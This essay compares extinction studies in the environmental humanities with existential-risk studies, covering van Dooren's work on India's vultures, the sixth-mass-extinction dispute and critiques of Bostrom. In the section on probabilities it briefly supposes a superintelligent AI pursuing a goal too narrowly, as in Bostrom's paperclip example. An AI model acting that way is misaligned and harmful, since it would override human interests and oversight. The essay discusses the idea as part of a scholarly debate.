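# Extinction studies in the environmental humanities and research on human-extinction risk

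## What are extinction studies and existential-risk studies, and where did each come from?

Extinction studies is a field of the humanities whose scholars ask what it means when a species dies out, who the loss matters to, and how the people who live through it should respond. It developed among philosophers and anthropologists, many of them in Australia, who were writing about vultures, flying foxes and seals. Existential-risk studies is a research field on how humanity might die out or permanently lose its future, and how to prevent that. It developed mainly at Oxford and Cambridge, among people who worried about nuclear war, engineered viruses and machines more intelligent than humans. Both fields are young and the word "extinction" is central to both, but their members have had little direct exchange.

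### Extinction studies

Extinction studies belongs to the environmental humanities, in which philosophers, historians, anthropologists and literary scholars work on environmental questions. The anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, the philosopher Thom van Dooren, and Matthew Chrulew, a humanities scholar at Curtin University in Perth, did the most to make extinction a subject of its own in that field. In 2011 they formed the Extinction Studies Working Group, a loose network whose twelve listed members included the theorist Donna Haraway. The group named time, death, generations and extinction as the themes of its work. In its account, death normally serves life by nourishing the generations that follow, but extinction cuts off that inheritance.

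Also in 2011, Rose and van Dooren edited an issue of the *Australian Humanities Review* titled "Unloved Others". Contributors wrote about ticks, matsutake mushrooms, bogong moths, vultures and flying foxes, none of which are favourites of fund-raising campaigns. In *Extinction in Public*, a friendly but critical study of the field, O'Key (2023) notes that later writers often credit the phrase "a time of extinctions" to the issue's introduction.

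A year later Rose and van Dooren helped found the journal *Environmental Humanities*, which van Dooren co-edited until 2020. O'Key calculated that by late 2021 it had published more than a hundred articles that dealt with extinction, about 40 per cent of its output. That probably overstates the amount of research on extinction itself, since O'Key also notes that contributors often invoke an age of extinctions when their main topic is something else.

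Van Dooren's first book, *Flight Ways* (2014), follows five birds in trouble: the vultures of India, the albatrosses of Midway, the penguins of Sydney Harbour, the whooping cranes of North America and the crows of Hawai'i (BBVA Foundation, 2025). Van Dooren calls the method "field philosophy", in which the philosopher works through a question on the spot with the scientists and communities who live with the animal. The book also introduced the "dull edge of extinction", van Dooren's name for a long unravelling that starts before the last individual dies and continues afterwards. In 2017 Rose, van Dooren and Chrulew edited the collection *Extinction Studies*, whose subjects include the golden lion tamarin, monk seals and leatherback turtles.

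Rose died in 2018, and Chrulew and De Vos (2019) dedicated the essays in an issue of *Cultural Studies Review* to her in their introduction, *Extinction*. The issue came out of a workshop the group held in Western Australia in 2016 and continued the interest in unloved creatures. Rick De Vos, for instance, wrote about a flatworm, an earthworm and a fish whose disappearance people blame on the flooding of Lake Pedder in Tasmania in 1972.

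The working group was active for roughly a decade, and its website came down in September 2025. By then the subject had spread well beyond it. In *Extinction studies across the disciplines* (2024), Huggan, Dunn and colleagues describe a doctoral programme at the University of Leeds, with funding from the Leverhulme Trust, in which every student must work in at least two disciplines. They complain that work on extinction tends to be either biological or cultural, and want it to be both. In September 2025 the BBVA Foundation announced that van Dooren had won its 100,000-euro Biophilia Award, which was presented in Madrid in early 2026. The previous winner was Ursula Heise, a literary scholar who had also written a book on extinction.

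### Existential-risk studies

Novelists were imagining the end of humankind by the early nineteenth century, and in 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that nuclear war might cause it. Existential-risk studies emerged as an academic field much later and is usually traced to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is terminal for a whole people, but Bostrom still classes it as local. An existential risk is global and terminal. Its adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail ...".

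The definition has two parts. The first is extinction, as in an all-out nuclear war that left no survivors. The second is lost potential, which can happen while people go on living. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors never regained present levels of technology, perhaps because earlier generations had burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, Bostrom would still count the outcome as an existential disaster. He measures potential against a "posthuman" future, in which technology has given people abilities far beyond those they have now. The definition therefore covers even a humanity that lived on in comfort but whose technology stopped for ever short of that point.

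Other species have a small place in this scheme. Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as endurable global risks, along with moderate global warming and economic recessions, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. He also leaves biodiversity loss off his list of ways humanity might suddenly die out, because he thinks it is too unlikely to cause that. He does mention ecological destruction elsewhere in the paper as something that could stop survivors from rebuilding. On this definition, a die-off of birds or insects is an existential risk only if it threatens to end intelligent life or cripple its prospects.

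Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion. He argued that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the chance were 1 per cent, because so much is at stake.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), one of the field's best-known books, came out of the institute. By its own account, the institute closed on 16 April 2024 because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university said little in public about its reasons. A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.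 Its researchers published widely on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 (Feder, 2026, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*). It is now one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. In 2025 it launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, whose first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, and it plans to admit doctoral students in autumn 2027. In the United States, the physicist Daniel Holz runs the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, and Stanford has an Existential Risks Initiative. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark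 started, helps fund the Chicago laboratory.

The work at these places is often more practical than the 2002 paper. A founder of the Stanford initiative is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein, as a reserve for a food shortage. Some Cambridge researchers have worked inside government agencies on arms control. Historians of the field now describe three waves, and associate only the first with Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future.

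### The sixth mass extinction

Much of the urgency in extinction studies comes from the scientific claim that the Earth is in, or is entering, a sixth mass extinction. Van Dooren usually says that "many experts" now call it that, as in the BBVA Foundation's *Thom van Dooren advocates a "multispecies ethics" to address the biodiversity crisis* (2026). This caution is wise because other experts disagree.

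Species die out all the time at a low rate, which biologists call the background rate. Five times in the past half-billion years, losses rose far above that rate in mass extinctions, usually defined as the loss of at least 75 per cent of all species. The most recent, 66 million years ago, wiped out every dinosaur except the birds.

Nothing close to that has happened yet. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, estimated that about a million animal and plant species face extinction. O'Key cites an estimate of some eight million species on Earth, of which scientists have named only two million. Losing all the threatened species would remove about an eighth of the total, which is a sixth of the way to the threshold. The case for a sixth mass extinction therefore has to rest on how fast species are disappearing and on what will happen if the losses continue.

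Gerardo Ceballos, an ecologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and Paul Ehrlich of Stanford made that case in 2023 by counting genera, which are groups of related species. When the last species in a genus dies out, a whole branch of evolution is lost. They concluded that entire genera are vanishing, which they called a "mutilation of the tree of life" (Stanford University, 2023).

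John Wiens of the University of Arizona and Kristen Saban, now at Harvard, disputed the label in several papers in 2025. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025), they object that Ceballos and Ehrlich looked only at land vertebrates, which make up less than 2 per cent of living species. Wiens and Saban used the International Union for Conservation of Nature's database to examine more than 163,000 plant and animal species in over 22,000 genera. They found that 102 of those genera, fewer than one in two hundred, had died out in the past 500 years. Among ray-finned fishes, four genera had died out, or 0.08 per cent. According to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* (2025), about three-quarters of the lost genera had lived only on islands, and the rate of loss peaked around 1900.

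Wiens and Saban also argued in October 2025 that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones, as the Arizona Daily Star (2025) summarised. Most past extinctions happened on islands, typically after people had brought in invasive species, whereas most known species live on the mainland, where the main threat is habitat loss. This weakens any forecast that extends the island losses to the whole planet, but it also means that a decline in island extinctions offers little reassurance about mainland species that are losing their habitat. Wiens accepts this. He told Science News that climate change could still wipe out 30 or 40 per cent of all species within a hundred years, and that a mass extinction would require about twice that loss.

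Ceballos and Ehrlich, who defend the label, say that Wiens and Saban are measuring the wrong thing. They told CNN that the species lost in the past century would have taken thousands of years to disappear at the normal pace. Ehrlich also told Science News that counting extinct species means little "if you're losing all the insects except a small population of each one".

Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine, who had reviewed the evidence themselves in 2022, object to the arithmetic. They say that Wiens and Saban, in an opinion piece of February 2025, divided the known extinctions by all identified species, including the many that nobody has evaluated. About 300 mollusc species are known to be extinct, which is 5 per cent of the roughly 6,000 that biologists have evaluated but a far smaller share of all molluscs. The correction is fair, though 5 per cent holds for molluscs in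 general only if the evaluated species resemble the rest. It affects the later count of genera less, because that count used evaluated groups from the start. Wiens and Saban replied in August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

Wiens and Saban have the stronger argument under the 75 per cent definition, since even the molluscs are far from that threshold. But their opponents are mostly talking about the pace and direction of extinction, which a threshold based only on completed losses can't measure. The review *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* finds that comparisons with the fossil record still leave it uncertain whether species are now dying out faster than at any time since the dinosaurs.

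Politics has intensified the dispute. Cowie fears that playing down the problem helps those who want to dismantle the US Endangered Species Act. Leah Gerber, an ecologist at Arizona State University who took no part in the studies, fears that overstating it will damage scientists' credibility. Wiens and Saban themselves say that the Earth is on the brink of major biodiversity loss, and they consider avoiding a mass extinction far too modest a goal.

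Extinction studies does not depend on either outcome. O'Key already treats the label as an open scientific question and a useful shorthand. Many of the field's own cases, such as the crows and snails of Hawai'i, fit the island pattern that Wiens and Saban describe, and Ehrlich's complaint about dwindling insects resembles van Dooren's idea of the dull edge. In 2019 Chrulew and De Vos called the loss of nonhuman life "accelerating", which the new counts put in doubt, at least for completed extinctions. In the same passage they explained that they wanted to put that loss "front and centre" because "the mediated image of human disappearance obsesses us" almost as much as our species' power to change the Earth. They named no existential-risk researcher, and they seem to have had films and headlines in mind more than Bostrom's field.

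## What does extinction studies say is lost when a species dies out, and what follows for ethics?

A species is usually considered extinct when its last member dies. For the passenger pigeon of North America, that was Martha, who died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Van Dooren (2014), in *Flight Ways*, agrees that something important ended that day, but argues that most of the loss had already happened. Passenger pigeons had moved in flocks of hundreds of millions that blocked out the sun, and many animals and people had fed on them. Those flocks, and the food they provided, were gone long before Martha died, although by the usual definition the species existed until her death.

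### A way of life that each generation hands on

The argument starts from van Dooren's description of a species as a way of life that every generation has to pass on to the next. He uses the albatrosses of Midway, an atoll in the North Pacific, to show how much work this takes. Two birds form a bond, incubate an egg and then spend months flying between the island and the open sea to feed the chick. Their ancestors did the same for millions of years, and if enough chicks die, the line ends. On this view, a species is an achievement, and a joint one, because what a bird eats and where it can nest depend on the other species around it, often including people.

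If a species consists partly of relationships, it can be partly lost while some of its members are still alive, and its absence can continue to cause harm after they have died. This is the reasoning behind van Dooren's "dull edge of extinction". The last wild Hawaiian crow died in 2002, and for years afterwards the species survived only in captivity. It had been the islands' largest fruit-eating bird, so trees that relied on it to spread their seeds may have been harmed too.

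Rose did most to develop the working group's idea that death normally nourishes new life. In *Double Death*, she uses the term "double death" for the breakdown of this exchange and lists four forms of it. In the first, ecosystems lose so much that they cannot regain their diversity. In the second, species die out faster than new ones evolve, which she calls the death of evolution itself, "at least for a while". In the third, the work of earlier generations is undone, and the future shrinks with it. In the fourth, a person's own death loses its future, because the creatures and places that would have carried on from it are disappearing.

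The claim about evolution depends on extinction rates that biologists dispute, but double death can also happen locally. *Vultures and their People in India* (van Dooren, 2011) cites Rose's example of Australians baiting dingoes with a poison called 1080. A poisoned dingo's body stays toxic and kills the animals it would otherwise have fed.

The philosopher Vinciane Despret, who wrote for the working group's 2017 collection, makes the largest claim. She holds that each creature's sensations are one of the ways the world "lives and feels itself", so when a creature disappears, a part of reality goes with it. Van Dooren (2026) quotes this in his Biophilia Award lecture, *The Philosophy of Extinction*, to explain why a whole world is lost when a species dies out. Snails, for instance, live among chemical signals that people can hardly imagine. If a kind of snail dies out, nothing perceives the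 world in quite that way any more. But taken literally, Despret's claim applies to every creature that dies, so it does not yet explain what is special about the loss of a species.

### India's vultures

Van Dooren still counts the vultures of India among the starkest examples in his research. As late as 1985, some observers thought the white-backed vulture was the most numerous large raptor on Earth. India had vast numbers of cattle that most people did not eat, and vultures disposed of an estimated five to ten million carcasses of cows, camels and buffalo every year. A hundred birds could strip a cow carcass in half an hour, at no cost to anyone.

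India's vultures began to die of diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug that farmers gave to their cattle. Van Dooren reports that poverty was a major cause, because owners dosed old and sick animals to keep them working. *Pain of Extinction* (van Dooren, 2010) describes what happens to a vulture that feeds on a treated animal. Its kidneys fail, crystals of uric acid build up in its organs and cut into the tissue, and it dies in about two days. By 2011, about 97 per cent of the birds in India's three main vulture species had gone. Farmers in East Africa used similar drugs without the same result, largely because vultures there ate more wild animals. India's vultures had eaten well by living close to people, which also exposed them to the drug.

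The loss of vultures also affected people. Vultures used to finish a carcass before anthrax bacteria could form spores, which survive in soil for decades, and van Dooren reported fears that the disease would become more common without them. Dogs ate some of the carrion instead. According to a survey published in 2004, dogs bit about 17 million people a year in India and caused nearly all of its human rabies, which killed 25,000 to 30,000 people annually. Almost nine in ten of the dead came from poor or low-income groups. Bone collectors, who sold dry cattle bones to the fertiliser industry, had to wait longer for clean bones or clean them themselves.

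Funerals also changed. India's Parsis, a small community centred in Mumbai, had for centuries laid out their dead in "towers of silence" for vultures to eat, because they believe that dead flesh pollutes fire, water and air. Vultures grew scarcer at the towers from the 1970s, perhaps partly because doctors had begun to prescribe diclofenac to people. Some Parsis proposed keeping a small flock in an aviary to continue the practice. Some scientists withdrew their support because the bodies of people who had taken the drug could have poisoned the birds.

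In 2011 nobody had accurate figures for India's street dogs, and van Dooren could only report a fear that more people would die. Two economists, Frank and Sudarshan (2024), estimated the deaths in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*. They trace the vultures' collapse to the expiry of a patent on the drug, which opened the market to cheap generic versions. According to The Week's *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million*, they compared maps of vulture habitat with health records from more than 600 districts. If the loss of vultures was killing people, deaths should have risen most in the districts that suited the birds. Human deaths in those districts rose by an average of 4.2 per cent between 2000 and 2005, which implies about 104,000 extra deaths a year, or more than half a million over five years. Frank and Sudarshan value the damage at 69.4 billion dollars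 a year.

This kind of comparison cannot show what killed any particular person. It also depends on the assumption that no other change in those years hit the vulture districts harder than the rest. Even so, it is much better evidence than van Dooren had, and it supports the idea of the dull edge, because all those people died while vultures still existed. The vultures were what ecologists call functionally extinct, meaning that they survived but had become too rare to play their former part.

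Van Dooren expected full extinction to follow within years, but that has not happened. India banned diclofenac for cattle in 2006 and later banned several other painkillers that poison vultures, although Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reports that undercover buyers still found the banned drugs widely on sale. Choudhary (2026), in *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*, describes a slow recovery still threatened by electrocution and toxic drugs. Herald Goa's *Vultures disappear from 72% of nesting sites* (2026) reports that vultures are missing from nearly three-quarters of India's recorded nesting sites.

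The economists' figure measures what vultures did for people. Enough incinerators could in principle have prevented many of those human deaths. Extinction studies also counts the loss of the vultures' role in Parsi funerals and of their own way of life, which incinerators would not have replaced.

### Ethics without a system

Ecology alone cannot show that these losses create duties. Van Dooren points out that the vultures' decline made room for dogs, and that appeals to natural balance cannot settle which mix of animals India ought to have, so people have to take a side.

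The case for taking the vultures' side rests partly on the fact that people poisoned them and partly on a criticism of human exceptionalism, the belief that humans are separate from and superior to the rest of life. Van Dooren follows the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood, who thought this belief stops people from seeing other animals in ethical terms and hides how much people depend on them. The deaths in India support the point about dependence. It is harder to prove that animals have an ethical claim in their own right, and van Dooren argues for it mainly by describing what the animals are like.

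In the 2026 lecture, van Dooren says he avoids building an ethical "system" that people could carry from one case to the next. He thinks philosophers should use fieldwork to work out what people owe each species. Rose also thought that responsibilities depend on time and place. *Shimmer*, Rose's book about flying foxes, adds that other living beings witness how humans meet those responsibilities. O'Key notes that this ethics is universal as well as local, since it makes everyone accountable to the living world.

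This is why so much of the field's work takes the form of stories. Most people feel little when they read a long list of Latin names, but they may come to care about a bird once they know how it courts, feeds its young or responds to a death. Van Dooren hopes, but does not claim, that such stories will change what people do.

Scholars in the field use "witnessing" to mean telling a story even when it comes too late to save anything. Van Dooren describes it as an act of faithfulness to the dead or dying. Rose traced her idea of witnessing to conversations with a man who regarded dingoes as kin and knew that white Australians wanted to get rid of them. In an interview quoted in *Environmental Humanities* (2019), she said that a listener can't remain detached from such an account but can't become too involved either, because "it's not your story".

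Mourning has a practical purpose in this ethics. The biologist John Marzluff several times put a dead American crow out in the open and watched other crows fly down, scold and eventually leave. American crows sometimes avoid a place where one of them died for more than two years. Marzluff thinks the crows gather to learn about a danger. Van Dooren replies that they may also be grieving. He argues that if one dead crow is reason enough for crows to change their flight path, the loss of a whole species of crow should make people reconsider how they live.

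Grief does not reliably have that effect. In *Everyday Ecocide, Toxic Dwelling, and the Inability to Mourn*, Jones, Rigby and Williams (2020) describe a heatwave in Queensland in November 2018 that killed some 23,000 spectacled flying foxes, almost a third of the species, in two days. They hope that shared rituals of mourning could help change society, but concede that the anger and grief people already feel have not yet led to significant political action.

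### When claims conflict

An ethics that starts from particular cases soon faces competing claims. The political theorist Danielle Celermajer and colleagues discuss these in terms of multispecies justice, the view that people owe justice to other living beings and their relations as well as to humans. Jones and colleagues also use the term, in connection with slow damage such as habitat loss. Calling these claims matters of justice makes the demand stricter, because someone who ignores an animal's claim then wrongs the animal and is not merely unkind, but it doesn't determine whose claim should take priority.

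The rescue of the whooping crane shows how hard that can be. In the early twentieth century fewer than 20 of these North American birds were left, but by 2014 there were about 600. Wild cranes usually lay only two eggs a year, so scientists at the Patuxent research centre looked for ways to get more eggs. *Significant milestone whooping crane recovery* (2019) describes how they used a crane puppet to teach newly hatched chicks to eat. Some of the young birds later learned a migration route by following an ultralight aircraft.

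Van Dooren calls this "violent care". The captive cranes live diminished lives and undergo stressful artificial insemination. Conservationists use cranes of less threatened species as surrogates, and they kill animals that might prey on the endangered birds. In *A Day with Crows*, van Dooren describes a similar case in Hawai'i, where he watched the staff of a breeding centre care for captive crows on a property where feral pigs were being trapped and killed. He wants conservationists to keep asking who suffers for such programmes and on what grounds, though he does not conclude that the programmes are wrong. These questions at least make conservationists consider the surrogates and the pigs, but they don't settle how to weigh the pigs' lives against the crows'.

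In the Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific, the competing claims include those of people. The Mariana crow, or åga in Chamorro, disappeared from Guam after people accidentally introduced the brown tree snake. *Jingo* (2023), a short literary tribute to the bird, puts the remaining population at fewer than 200, all on the island of Rota. The snakes have not colonised Rota, but the Institute for Wildlife Studies' *Mariana Crows* reports a drastic decline there too over the past 30 years. Much now depends on how Chamorro landowners use their land, and van Dooren says efforts to protect the crow have often conflicted with the livelihoods and aspirations of the Chamorro people.

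Always putting the rarest species first would burden some people without consulting them. Van Dooren's approach has the advantage of including them in the discussion, but it provides no way to settle the matter if they and the conservationists still disagree.

### Three objections

In 2020 Michelle Bastian, a member of the working group, raised a difficulty that O'Key takes up. An ethics that depends on meeting an animal and learning its ways leaves out animals that disappear before anyone has described them. This may happen to some of the animals that live in communities on the carcasses of great whales on the deep-sea floor. *Flight Ways* itself cites an estimate that for every species on the lists of the endangered and extinct, at least a hundred more will probably vanish unrecorded.

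Van Dooren replied in 2022, in an essay on the extinction of unknown snails, that people can enter into an ethical encounter with creatures they will never meet face to face. This answers only half of Bastian's objection. It deals with distance, since most readers of *Flight Ways* will never meet an albatross either, but it works less well for species that nobody has found, because the method depends on describing how an animal lives. A writer can still mourn the disappearance of such species, but that is closer to a general principle than to a story about a particular animal.

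In 2021, Luke Donahue doubted whether the field still had a distinct idea of extinction. He argued that if relationships are the units of life, extinction begins to look like any other case of death and destruction. O'Key agrees that it would help to keep the ordinary definition. The vultures show why the objection matters, because the damage in India came from a collapse in which no species died out. The 2026 lecture restates the idea of the dull edge but does not address Donahue's objection.

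Jones and colleagues suggest a reply when they discuss ash dieback, a fungal disease that they expect to kill 98 per cent of the United Kingdom's 150 million ash trees. They call this devastation but not extinction, because resistant trees could restore the species over several centuries, which would be impossible after an extinction. The distinction also fits the vultures, which can recover because a few survived. It gives the last individuals more importance than the phrase "dull edge" suggests, but van Dooren could accept that, since *Flight Ways* grants that the usual definition is accurate as far as it goes. The distinction also makes Despret's lost world easier to understand, because other pigeons still perceive the world in much the same way after one pigeon dies, but none do after an extinction.

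O'Key objects on political grounds that the working group criticises other writers for failing to say which economic and political arrangements cause extinctions, yet never analyses capitalism. The group treats human exceptionalism as the root cause and hopes that readers who know more about animals will take on new responsibilities, which O'Key considers too individualistic. O'Key also cites the anthropologist Juno Salazar Parreñas, who has observed that people with the means to travel the world do most of this kind of fieldwork.

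The vulture case gives O'Key a good deal of support. Van Dooren himself says that Indians were far less likely to persecute vultures than people in many other countries, and Hindu tradition honours a vulture king, Jatayu. Respect for the birds did not save them from a cheap drug that poor farmers relied on. The main remedy was a ban on the drug, which works badly where pharmacies ignore it. Van Dooren puts poverty near the centre of his account, so the charge of individualism is not entirely fair. But O'Key's main objection still applies, because in the 2026 lecture van Dooren spoke of the "profoundly unequal ways" in which extinction affects communities and did not mention capitalism.

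## What do environmental humanities scholars object to in existential-risk studies, and do the objections hold?

Most of the explicit criticism of existential-risk studies comes from scholars who work near extinction studies, not from that field's founders. Joshua Schuster, who teaches English at Western University in Ontario, has the closest ties to the field. He wrote about coral for the 2019 issue that Chrulew and De Vos edited, then published the fullest critique, *Calamity Theory* (2021), with Derek Woods, who had studied forestry and ecology before moving to literature and media. The literary theorist Claire Colebrook and the political ecologist Audra Mitchell also work near extinction studies.

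They mainly criticize Bostrom. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Woods said that the book concentrates on the field's "early model", and that many people who now work on existential risk do policy research that makes little use of it. An objection to Bostrom's 2002 paper can therefore be correct without applying to much of the work at Cambridge or Stanford.

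### Other species

In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a short essay for the Heidelberg research centre CAPAS, Schuster points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk is odd. It covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might one day mean a machine, rather than human life or all life. If people developed every technology Bostrom hopes for and flourished for millions of years, but every wild animal died out along the way, no existential disaster would have happened under this definition.

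Schuster adds that researchers on human extinction ignore their best evidence, the animal extinctions happening in front of them, and that the loss of animals makes other threats to people worse. Bostrom could accept both points without changing the definition, because both concern animals' usefulness to humans. Schuster and Woods's point about giving AI human values is harder to accommodate. In the book's third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they observe that people have never brought their values into line with the interests of other animals. An AI that faithfully copied human values might copy that failure too.

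The objection holds against Bostrom's definition, though it is no reason to worry less about nuclear war. Bostrom could answer that a definition only marks out a subject, and that a cancer specialist does not deny that heart disease matters. But he also argues that existential risks should come first, so whatever the definition leaves out gets lower priority. A later version, in *Existential Risk* (2013), refers to intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development", and a future without wild animals might not be desirable. Toby Ord, for example, gives humanity a role as guardian of other species. The later wording helps, but it still makes the animals' place depend on what intelligent beings happen to want.

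### Genocide and the lost future

Bostrom in 2002 classed genocide as a local risk and compared even the worst wars and epidemics to ripples on a great sea, though he granted that they were tragic for the people they struck. Schuster calls this thinking "unnecessarily callous". Woods said on The Good Robot podcast that such language offends even people who have not been direct victims of genocidal violence. Kerry Mackereth, one of the hosts, gave the example of famines under the British Empire, which were surely existential for the communities that starved.

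The best defence of Bostrom's ranking comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose writing, according to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, helped inspire the field. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. In a world of eight billion, the second war kills only 80 million more people than the first. But survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, which is just a few thousand years old and may have nearly all of its history ahead of it, while the second war would end that history.

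Jones and colleagues use much the same reasoning about ash dieback, which they decline to call an extinction because the surviving trees could restore the species. If that argument holds for ash trees, it is hard to see why it would not hold for people.

But extinction studies also gives a reason to object to the word "local". If a species is a way of life that each generation hands on, so is a people. The human population may recover after a genocide, but the language, songs and obligations of the murdered people do not come back. Parfit's comparison measures how much future is lost in total, which leaves out this kind of loss and the fact that someone committed a crime. Ranking human extinction as the greater loss does not make any victim's death matter less, and Bostrom could have made his argument without comparing past catastrophes to ripples.

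The ranking is more dangerous when people use it to decide what to do. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each lives a hundred years, that makes 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives on average. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that even a tiny reduction in such a risk could plausibly have very high expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it.

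The online post *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström, who found it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning but feared where it could lead. He imagined a US president who learns that someone, somewhere in Germany, has a one-in-a-million chance of building a weapon that would kill everybody. A president who followed Bostrom's reasoning might decide to destroy Germany.

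Parfit's comparison concerns how bad two outcomes are, so it does not support the president's decision. A person can agree with Parfit and still believe that nobody may kill 80 million innocent people to remove a small risk. The president is wrong to treat the sum as the only thing that counts. The critics have good reason to worry about that habit, which also affects less extreme choices, such as whether to spend money on relieving a famine now or on slightly reducing a distant risk.

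### Probabilities for things that have never happened

Those sums require a probability, and Schuster and Woods complain that the field has no adequate account of the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one. The difference matters because the stakes are so large. With 10 million billion lives to lose, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 million lives, while the expected loss from an impossible event is zero.

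Researchers on existential risk largely admit the problem. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review from within the field, calls such estimates speculative. The blogger titotal explains why they can go so badly wrong in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Someone who guesses the population of Tanzania can rule out ten people and ten trillion, which limits how wrong the guess can be. There is no similar limit for a guess about the chance that bioterrorists will wipe out humanity by 2050.

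The numbers also change as people repeat them. Woods told The Good Robot that some would put the chance of AI driving humans extinct this century at one in six. One in six is Ord's figure in *The Precipice* for all existential risks together, including those that would leave survivors. He put the existential risk from AI at one in ten.

Some estimates are much better than others. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that scientists have relevant evidence and fairly well-established models for asteroid impacts, but suggests that for other risks, even years of research may not settle the order of magnitude. For AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while another estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. This should reveal dangers nobody had thought of, though it can't supply the missing track record.

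Refusing to give numbers would not solve the problem either. A government that spends a thousand times more on pandemics than on asteroids has made a rough judgement about both risks, and a written estimate at least lets other people dispute that judgement. Schuster and Woods accept some calculation but object to relying on it so heavily. They are right to object to arguments that multiply a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous number of lives. Their objection is weaker when the estimated risk is 1 per cent or more, because such a risk would justify a serious effort even if the estimate were several times too high.

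They most doubt the superintelligence scenario, in which AI becomes far more capable than people. They think Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clips may be impossible, and they ask who would program such a thing. But Bostrom's point applies to any goal that a machine pursues too narrowly.

Their doubt looks weaker in 2026 than when the book came out in 2021, because AI has become far more capable. The objections about other species, genocide, intelligence and colonial history do not depend on when superintelligence arrives, and the objection to transhumanism becomes more urgent if that happens soon.

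### Would safety end the need for care?

Bostrom hopes that humans will eventually use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of their own minds. Schuster and Woods think this would destroy what it was meant to save. They find it strange that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" meant to existentialist philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir. For her, a person is a mortal body among other people and must make sense of life without guarantees. In Schuster and Woods's view, people care for each other because they can lose each other. They quote Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger: "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible." A superintelligence that could create and eliminate species at will would also leave little for ecology to study.

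Their alternative is Rose's "ecological existentialism", from *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011), in which people accept the joys and hazards of being tied to other species and expect no rescue from outside. Rose developed the idea in work on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia, not as a reply to Bostrom.

Schuster and Woods's toughest opponent is the left-wing philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody may change. People already depend on medicine and machines, so Brassier sees no natural balance to protect and wants to remake human life for the sake of justice. Schuster and Woods answer that some changes could not be undone, and that people should not use their freedom to revise their lives in a way that ends that freedom. This is a good argument for caution about irreversible steps, but it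 doesn't justify keeping any particular illness or dying at 80 instead of 180.

Longer lives would not make people invulnerable either. Someone who lived for a thousand years could still lose a friend, and probably would. Schuster and Woods partly concede this when they point out, following Brassier, that even transhuman minds would one day face the end of the universe. If posthumans remained finite, they would still have something to care about.

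Jonas is also an awkward ally for these critics, because existential-risk researchers could adopt one of his rules: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He disagrees with Bostrom in that he finds no duty to reach utopia, only a duty to leave a world in which people can still live and be responsible for one another.

The objection succeeds on this point. People can want fewer nuclear weapons without thinking it would be a disaster if humanity stayed contented but never became posthuman. Cremer and Kemp note in *Democratising Risk* that not everyone in the field thinks it would be.

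Schuster and Woods are less convincing about what should replace transhumanism. They doubt that the mass surveillance Bostrom has considered could stop every would-be destroyer, and suggest that the only way to reduce the danger may be to persuade everyone to share the planet. Sharing would reduce many causes of war, but persuasion, like surveillance, could fail if it missed one person with an engineered virus. They also admit that the political institutions for such sharing have not been invented.

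### Intelligence as the measure of a life

Colebrook goes further in an essay on extinction and disability that Schuster and Woods discuss. She argues that Bostrom identifies humanity with intelligence, an ability, rather than with the human species, so that losing this ability counts as extinction while the killing of a people counts "merely" as genocide. She thinks anyone who reasons this way has already begun to sort lives into those more and less worth saving. In *Unthinkable Extinction* (2019), she also accuses the Future of Humanity Institute of trying to secure the future with the same managerial outlook that wrecked the planet, and of taking for granted that this world must be saved.

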